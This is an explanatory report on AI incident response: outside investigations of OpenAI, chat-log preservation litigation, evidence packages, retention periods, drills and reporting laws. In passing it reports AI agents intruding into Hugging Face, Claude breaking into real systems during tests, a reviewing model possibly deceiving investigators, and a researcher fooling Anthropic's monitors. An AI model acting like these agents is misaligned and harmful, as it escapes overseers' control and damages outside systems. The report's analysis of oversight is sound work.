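METR had already described what independent investigators need, which The Decoder lists as access to the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. At OpenAI, the team spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually received nearly complete transcripts for one week. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The team therefore could not resample the model's decisions, a step Anthropic took after its own incidents.

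OpenAI also chose the dates, agreed a list of seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. The questions excluded how well its safeguards worked and how well it responded. As a result, the report provides no outside check on OpenAI's account of who knew about the agents' behaviour in May and June.

Critics object, with some justification, that this was not an independent investigation. A company can influence the findings by setting the dates and questions, even if it never edits the text, and outsiders who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes.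 OpenAI did limit them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100.

OpenAI also deserves some credit. It had planned a single two-day visit but extended the work after the team pointed out gaps in the data.

Another weakness was that the AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself carried out about 5 percent of the activity. Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted the explanations of the agents it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it deceived them. Another investigation could have a different company's model reread a random sample of the transcripts and have people settle any disagreements between the models.

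### A court order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 over its use of news articles, and other publishers joined. ChatGPT conversations are evidence because they may show it reproducing those articles. In January 2025 the publishers told the court that OpenAI was deleting some conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete.

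Almost four months later, OpenAI still had not said whether it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even to data that a user had asked OpenAI to delete or that a privacy law might require it to delete.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their data at all.

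OpenAI asked the district judge to overturn the order. OpenAI's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) argues that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and broke the company's commitment to let users control their data. This objection is serious because people had relied on that commitment when they deleted their chats, and most of those chats presumably had nothing to do with newspapers.

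According to the follow-up order, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI also argued that the few conversations it deleted could add little because it was already keeping tens of billions. This argument is weaker because a large archive can still be biased. Suppose 100 conversations in every million contain a copied article, and users delete half of those but only 5 percent of the rest. The remaining archive would contain about 53 such conversations per million, whatever its size.

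OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers. It must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

#### The dispute over samples

The publishers also asked to examine 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI later fought the order to hand them over, but a district judge upheld it in January 2026 and found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy (ruling quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024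 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). OpenAI would probably have kept most of those conversations without the preservation order.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that OpenAI already had searchable logs without personal details, and that the publishers had to settle for the sample because OpenAI misdescribed those logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also say an employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier statements (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

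OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

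A random sample like this can measure how often something happens, but it is unlikely to show what happened to one person. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any particular one. Someone investigating an injury needs to search the full archive. The company should therefore know in advance which records it holds, where they are and whether staff can search them, because outsiders cannot easily check this themselves.

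### What an evidence package holds

An evidence package is the set of records an outsider needs to reconstruct an incident. The table compares a full package with what METR and Redwood Research had.

| Record | Question it answers | Access in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and weights | Would the model do it again? | None to the main model |
| Settings and prompts | What instructions and limits did the model have? | Instructions published only in summary |
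| Transcripts with tool calls | What did the model try to do, and why? | A bit over 90 percent of board activity for one week |
| Network logs | Which outside systems did it reach? | Not among the main sources |
| Staff decisions | Who knew, and who decided? | Outside the agreed questions |
| Clock times | In what order did things happen? | Start and end of each run, with the rest estimated |

Prompts are easy to save but also easy to overlook. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report on the intrusion left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Decisions are harder to save because staff often make them in calls, so someone has to write down what the team decided, who decided it and what that person knew at the time.

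Brindle can use hashes to make later changes to a package detectable. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Brindle sends the list of hashes to someone outside the response team, such as its auditor, because if Brindle kept the only list, anyone able to change a file could also replace its hash. An investigator can later recompute the hashes and compare them with the list.

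Sealing files proves only that they have not changed since they were sealed. Sealing the Brindle transcripts at 16:30 on Tuesday would have protected what remained in the archive, but the first 90 minutes were already lost.

Investigators should work on copies, and a separate log should record who opened each file, when and why. No one who can open the files should be able to edit that log. OpenAI let only a small, audited legal and security team open the chats it held under the court order.

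#### Suspending deletion

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. Someone with authority defines its scope, such as all repair conversations since 09:00 on Tuesday. Engineers mark those records, and the deletion software skips them until someone lifts the hold. Staff also have to stop deletion in backups, suppliers' logs and their own chat messages.

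Brindle can test a hold with two dummy conversations due for deletion within the hour. Staff place a hold on one and check that it survives while the other is deleted. They then lift the hold and check that the first conversation is deleted too. This protects users, because a hold that nobody can lift would keep their conversations permanently.

### How long to keep records

Companies and regulators set very different periods, partly because they have different records in mind.

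| Source | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | ChatGPT conversations that users delete | Deleted within 30 days |
| OpenAI's policy | Developers' inputs and outputs | Removed from logs after 30 days |
| OpenAI's zero-retention contracts | Inputs and outputs | Never stored |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Kept for at least six months |
| EU code of practice | Documentation of serious incidents | Kept for at least five years |

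OpenAI's retention periods are maximums, with exceptions for legal or security needs, while the EU's are minimums. The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems used in hiring but probably not a chatbot that discusses microwaves. The code of practice applies to signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

Thirty days is shorter than the two months or more that Anthropic took to discover the false police tip. But customers' conversations, unlike Anthropic's test transcripts, may contain medical problems, family quarrels or trade secrets.

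EU privacy law requires data minimisation: a company may hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where privacy law provides otherwise. Deleting conversations protects users because hackers cannot steal them and courts cannot order the company to produce them. Removing names gives less protection, because people often identify themselves in what they write. But someone harmed by a chatbot may need the same records to prove it, so keeping them can also protect users.

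Microsoft advises companies to settle this conflict before an incident, because waiting does not make the decision easier. A company can avoid much of the conflict by setting a separate retention period for each kind of record. Brindle could keep its prompts, settings, model versions and decisions for five years, since they contain almost no customer data.

Transcripts are the difficult part. Brindle gets 60 repair questions an hour around the clock, so it holds about 360 conversations under its six-hour rule. A 30-day rule would raise that to 43,200 and a six-month rule to about 262,000. If one conversation in 100 leads to a complaint or an alert, Brindle could keep only those for six months, about 2,600 in all, and delete the rest after 30 days. It would still lose the ordinary conversations around any incident that went unnoticed for a month, and would have to accept that loss to protect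 privacy.

### Reconstructing an incident from the records

A company can test whether its records are good enough by giving them to someone who was not present for the incident. Brindle's controllers run a faulty copy of the chatbot for an afternoon, with colleagues playing the customers. The copy uses an outdated oven manual and sometimes issues a dummy refund. Staff respond as they would to a real incident and assemble the evidence package.

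The outsider could be an engineer from another company. This person gets the package, two days and no help, and has to answer six questions:

- When did the fault begin?
- What had changed?
- How many customers received bad advice?
- Who stopped it, and what did they know at the time?
- When did the last bad answer go out?
- What did the chatbot do that still needs repair?

The controllers keep the true answers and plant three problems in the outsider's copy of the records. They set one server's clock seven minutes fast, remove ten minutes of transcripts, and change one transcript so that a refund appears as cancelled there but as paid in the payment log. The outsider should find all three. The outsider may answer that the records are insufficient when that is true, and loses more points for a confident wrong answer than for an admitted gap.

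The outsider also picks 100 requests at random from the web server's log and looks for each one in the transcripts, much as Wijk and colleagues did with the agents' messages. If all 100 are there, Brindle can be 95 percent confident that it has transcripts for at least 97 percent of the requests in the log. The log has to come from a separate system, or the same fault could remove a conversation from both the log and the transcripts.

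Suppose the outsider identifies the old manual but counts 31 affected customers instead of 40, because the other nine were in the missing ten minutes and the outsider did not notice the gap. Numbering the conversations in order would have made the gap visible. The outsider also cannot tell who switched off repair answers, because the only record is a message that reads "ok, go ahead". Brindle needs a decision log to fix that.

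After handing in the answers, the outsider interviews the staff and may revise the answers. Each revision points to something that people knew but had not recorded. At OpenAI, the investigators first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A short glossary in the package would prevent such mistakes, even after the staff who know the terms have left.

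The controllers then stage a second incident that nobody declares, so no hold protects its records. Forty-five days later, a different outsider receives the records that remain. If this person can still work out which customers are at risk, Brindle has little reason to keep transcripts longer. If not, Brindle can use the unanswered questions to identify which records it needs to keep longer, and go on deleting the rest on schedule.

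## What AI companies say they have tested, and what the law requires

Almost everything outsiders know about how AI companies respond to incidents comes from real incidents. Companies seldom publish when they rehearse, how long the rehearsed response took or what went wrong, so to learn about rehearsals, outsiders have to rely on questionnaires, safety policies and remarks to journalists.

### The 2025 survey

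In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked leading developers which parts of an emergency response they had in place. Of the seven companies it graded that summer, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI answered, and the other four (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek) did not.

| Element | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
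| Tested a full worldwide rollback within 12 hours, in the past year | Ticked | Ticked | Not ticked, but cited its GPT-4o rollback |
| Tested rapid restriction of capabilities, in the past year | Ticked | Ticked | Not ticked, but described the ability |
| Held a full live emergency drill or simulation, in the past year | Not ticked | Not ticked | Not ticked |
| Has a written plan with a trigger, a named commander and a 24-hour roster | Ticked | Not ticked | Not ticked, but described plans, response leads and on-call rotations |
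| Has 24-hour contacts with government agencies | Ticked | Not ticked | Not ticked |

None of the three companies claimed to have run a live drill. Zhipu and xAI presumably saw a tested rollback as different from a live drill. If so, they had tested the software that restores an old model, but perhaps not whether staff would notice a fault and find the person authorized to order the rollback.

xAI's answers show the gap most clearly, since it ticked both technical tests but not the written plan. It also reported only four full-time staff on its technical safety teams. Four people sharing a round-the-clock roster would each be on call for 42 hours a week. Operations engineers could take some of those shifts, but they would need a written rule on when to withdraw a model.

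A tick is hard to interpret because the rollback option combines several claims. A company that ticks it is claiming that it can restore an earlier version everywhere, including for its own staff, within 12 hours, and that it has tested this in the past year. A company that took 13 hours would have to leave the box empty, as would one that had never tried. Even an accurate tick may rest on a single test. One success puts the lower 95 percent confidence limit on the procedure's success rate at only 5 percent, and ten successes in a row would raise it to 74 percent.

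OpenAI ticked only "Other" and wrote its own answer, citing the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025, which outsiders can check against the company's postmortems. That rollback took around 24 hours, twice the survey's limit, and restored a version with the same fault. Readers can learn more about OpenAI's readiness from this answer than about xAI's from its two ticks.

The institute could get better evidence by asking when the last rollback happened, how long it took, who ordered it and what went wrong. A company could still lie, but it would have to invent details that its own employees would know to be false. Asking what went wrong is probably the most revealing, because the published exercises at Google nearly always revealed some failure.

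### OpenAI's promise of yearly drills

OpenAI (2023) committed to safety drills in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Its Safety Advisory Group, which draws staff from across the company, would call for the drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and the Preparedness team would manage them.

OpenAI meant the drills to build "muscle memory" and to test how its default response held up under "the pressures of our business or our culture". The GPT-4o release and the executives' replies to worried employees later showed that those pressures were worth testing for.

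The policy also had a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly. The Preparedness team could ask the advisory group for an urgent review, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership could also act without waiting for the group. The policy stated clearly who could decide, but OpenAI did not set a pass mark for the drills or promise to publish the results.

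OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, and still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The newer document describes an incident response plan but not the yearly drill. Its channels for detecting incidents include automated monitoring, support tickets, regulators and the press. It names the companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo in California and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, but not the person who would run the response.

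Two passages in OpenAI's 2026 framework are worth testing in a drill. Under the first, staff "may" write a retrospective "if needed", so they could close an incident without one. In the second, OpenAI describes reporting to authorities as drawing on the investigation and the repairs, but where the law allows only 24 hours, staff will have to report before they have finished either.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI wrote stricter escalation rules, which also need rehearsing. The Preparedness team was supposed to manage the drills but no longer exists, so another team has to take them over.

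### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also promised to run exercises to prepare for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or a severe jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It made this promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It has since rewritten the policy. In December 2025 Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its response to safety incidents and serves as its compliance document under California law.

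In a July 2026 overview of its safety practices, Anthropic describes how people can report problems but does not mention incident drills. Users can write to a safety address, and security researchers can use a disclosure form or a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. Employees have an emergency alerting system, a general forum for safety concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the scaling policy.

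Anthropic says the emergency system is for potentially harmful uses of its services. But in the incidents it disclosed in 2026, Claude broke into real systems during tests, and no customer was misusing it. An employee who saw this might reasonably be unsure where to report it. Anthropic could check by describing such a case to 20 employees and asking each to send a test report. If eight sent theirs to the general forum, the company would need to know how quickly anyone reads the forum at night.

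The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly covers what the company does when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Internal governance bodies review the response, and the company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not yet reduced. The framework does not commit the company to incident drills. Google's operations engineers have run large disaster exercises since 2006, so the company has the expertise and could include a faulty model in the next exercise.

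All three companies describe detection and reporting in more detail than rehearsal. Their frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, so they might not cover a chatbot that omits a safety warning.

Internal use is another weak point. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework, saying it leaves necessary flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the technology changes this fast, but the most serious incidents of summer 2026 happened during companies' own tests. A company could stay flexible about its safeguards and still promise to hold a yearly rehearsal of stopping an internal model.

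### Planning for the day after

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in October 2026 that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios. These sound like tabletop exercises. The spokesperson did not say whether anyone practises a shutdown.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, which they thought would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. Anthropic declined to comment.

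The planning centred on political consequences. Executives assumed that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut down AI after a disaster, and the work focused mainly on educating members of Congress beforehand. The companies wanted to influence the laws that politicians would then turn to.

Some of this belongs in an incident exercise, because calls from officials and journalists will interrupt responders in the first hours. But a scenario that begins with public anger starts after the functions that could have limited the harm have failed. A company could use the same cyberattack but start the exercise several hours earlier, with an ambiguous alert, to test whether the players can stop their model before the power goes off.

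Curi also mentions a bipartisan proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI. Experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. Even a kill switch for a company's own servers needs regular testing. At OpenAI, a checkpoint that staff had missed was still running ten days after the 19 July alert.

### What companies must report

In the 2025 survey, OpenAI and xAI said they had no written policy requiring them to tell any outside body when testing showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk. Zhipu said its policy required it to tell a regulator. New laws require companies to report certain incidents, but not every worrying test result.

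California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
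|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
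| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. Another is someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, if this causes death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. New York's amended law uses largely the same definition.

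The EU's definition of a reportable incident is wider than California's. Suppose a chatbot's flattery persuades a user to make a fatal decision. In the EU, the developer would have ten days to report the death if the model's behaviour had led to it. In California, the developer would probably not have to report it, because the developer never lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

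The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. No one was hurt, so it would probably count under California law only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way that law describes. Under the EU code it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, although it is less clear how far the code covers an unreleased research model. If the code did apply, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the breach, five days after it compared evidence with Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly announced its involvement on 21 July.

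These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or, under the EU code, when it learns of its model's part in it. Anthropic took about three months to discover that Claude had broken into an outside system, and no reporting deadline would have started during that time. A company with poor monitoring therefore has fewer deadlines to meet. Lawmakers could require companies to test how quickly they notice incidents, though they could hardly require reports of incidents nobody has noticed.

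None of the three rules requires a company to rehearse its incident response. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a company can do that without trying the procedure. The EU code comes closest by expecting signatories to test their security with simulated attacks. Two decades ago, by contrast, US federal agencies already had to exercise or test their incident response every year.

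SB 53 may discourage companies from promising drills. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI moved its yearly drill from the voluntary Preparedness Framework into the document it uses for compliance, a missed drill could become a violation, so it would have good reason to leave the promise where it is. Legislators could remove this disincentive by requiring every large developer to run a yearly drill.

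METR's template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), has a section on readiness to respond to serious incidents. METR wrote the template to match the EU code and SB 53, but says it does not believe that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### A 24-hour reporting test

California sets the shortest deadline in the table, giving the developer 24 hours to tell an authority suited to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. Staff therefore also have to work out whom to call. A company can rehearse this over one weekend.

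In this invented scenario, 15 hospitals schedule drug doses with an agent that runs on the developer's model. At 18:00 on a Friday, one hospital reports that the agent twice restored a dose a nurse had cancelled, and that a patient was injured. This may well be a loss of control that caused an injury, and patients in the other 14 hospitals could be in immediate danger.

The controllers play the hospitals and the authority, and the players switch off a test copy of the agent. Nobody contacts a real emergency service. The players still have to find the number they would call, and a controller checks it against a list prepared before the exercise.

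| Hour | Inject | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital's message arrives in the ordinary support queue | Support staff page the incident lead within 30 minutes |
| 1 | A second hospital reports that a cancelled dose has come back | The lead connects the reports, tells all 15 hospitals to schedule doses by hand, and has the agent switched off |
| 2 | The lawyer who handles incident reports does not answer | The lead calls the deputy named in the plan |
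| 4 | An engineer suspects the hospitals' own software | The team prepares to report anyway and marks the cause as unconfirmed |
| 8 | The authority asks which hospitals are still at risk | The team sends a list within 30 minutes |
| 14 | Logs show that a third hospital has had the fault since Wednesday | The team corrects its first report and warns that hospital |

The timer starts when the first message arrives, and the team should send its first report by hour 6. This leaves 18 hours to recover if it calls the wrong agency or nobody there answers. A lawyer might argue that the company "discovers" an incident only when an engineer confirms it, but that argument could fail, and waiting for confirmation would leave patients in danger.

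The new information given to the team at hour 4 of the exercise is the most important. Engineers dislike reporting a cause that may turn out to be wrong, and lawyers dislike admitting fault. The company can avoid both problems by separating what it has observed from what it suspects in the report. California's ordinary 15-day report requires little more than the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A team that can write those four items at hour 5 does not need to wait for the investigation.

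Reports often fail because one person in the chain is unreachable. Suppose a report has to pass through five people, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of answering within four hours on a weekend. The chance that all five answer in time is only 59 percent. If each has a deputy who is just as likely to answer, the chance that someone answers at every step rises to 95 percent. The company can get most of this benefit by letting the incident lead send the first report alone.

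The same facts would also trigger other reporting deadlines. Once New York's law is in force, the developer would have until 18:00 on Monday to report there, and the EU code would allow 15 days for serious harm to a patient's health. The controllers can ask for drafts of all three reports to compare them. If one report lists 15 affected hospitals and another lists three, the team has probably confused the hospitals that use the agent with those that have seen the fault.

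On another weekend, the controllers run a decoy incident. The agent suggests a wrong dose, a nurse rejects it, and the agent complies. The team should still investigate, but it should conclude that California's 24-hour rule does not apply and record why.

### Whether outsiders should watch the drills

Companies could publish their scores from tests like this, but readers would have to trust that the companies had not picked the best ones. If a company has a 50 percent chance of passing each drill and holds four a year, it has a 94 percent chance of at least one pass to announce. An outside observer who knew about every drill could report the failures too.

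Anthropic published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

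The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed before publication. The finding is therefore good evidence that the public version left out something important, but weaker evidence of how well the monitors would work during an incident.

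An outside researcher has also tested Anthropic's monitoring directly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher spent weeks inside the company, acting in place of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming, and METR believes that monitoring these would have exposed the plan almost immediately. Such a plan would be much harder for current models to hide. The same arrangement would suit a drill in which the researcher deliberately sets off an alert and times how long staff take to stop the activity.

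Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case for placing outsiders inside companies. Many risks depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its models and on how staff respond to worrying behaviour, and someone who tests only the finished model can't see either. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The Hugging Face intrusion still supports its argument, since the agents misbehaved months before any final test would have happened.

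Embedded observers can also attend unannounced drills. Arranging a visit gives staff warning, but someone who already works in the building can send a seeded report on any night. However, observers may become friendly with the people they assess. Rotating the observers and letting them choose some of the drill dates would help.

A company has the strongest case for confidentiality when a drill exposes a weakness it has not yet fixed. A public account of how to switch off a monitor would help an attacker, and a model might learn the method from its training data. Even a containment time can be sensitive, because an attacker can learn from it how long the company takes to react. Staff may also admit mistakes less readily if they expect those mistakes to be reported in the news.

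Commercial secrets are a weaker reason to keep drill results private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything because some information concerns computing power and training, and some could be used by malicious people. But an observer can report that nobody answered a page for 50 minutes without revealing anything about how the company trains its models.

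Under a newer arrangement that began in October 2026, Anthropic gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, but the public may not see all the evidence the team finds. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

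METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A drill observer should have at least these rights, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust, even though they still cannot check the conclusions themselves.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the drill results first and the details later. The observer would immediately report how many drills the company held, which functions failed and whether anyone missed a legal deadline. Exact times and the details of each weakness would follow once the company had fixed it, or after 90 days unless the observer agreed that it was still too dangerous to publish. Until then, the company could remove technical details, but the count would still include every failed drill.
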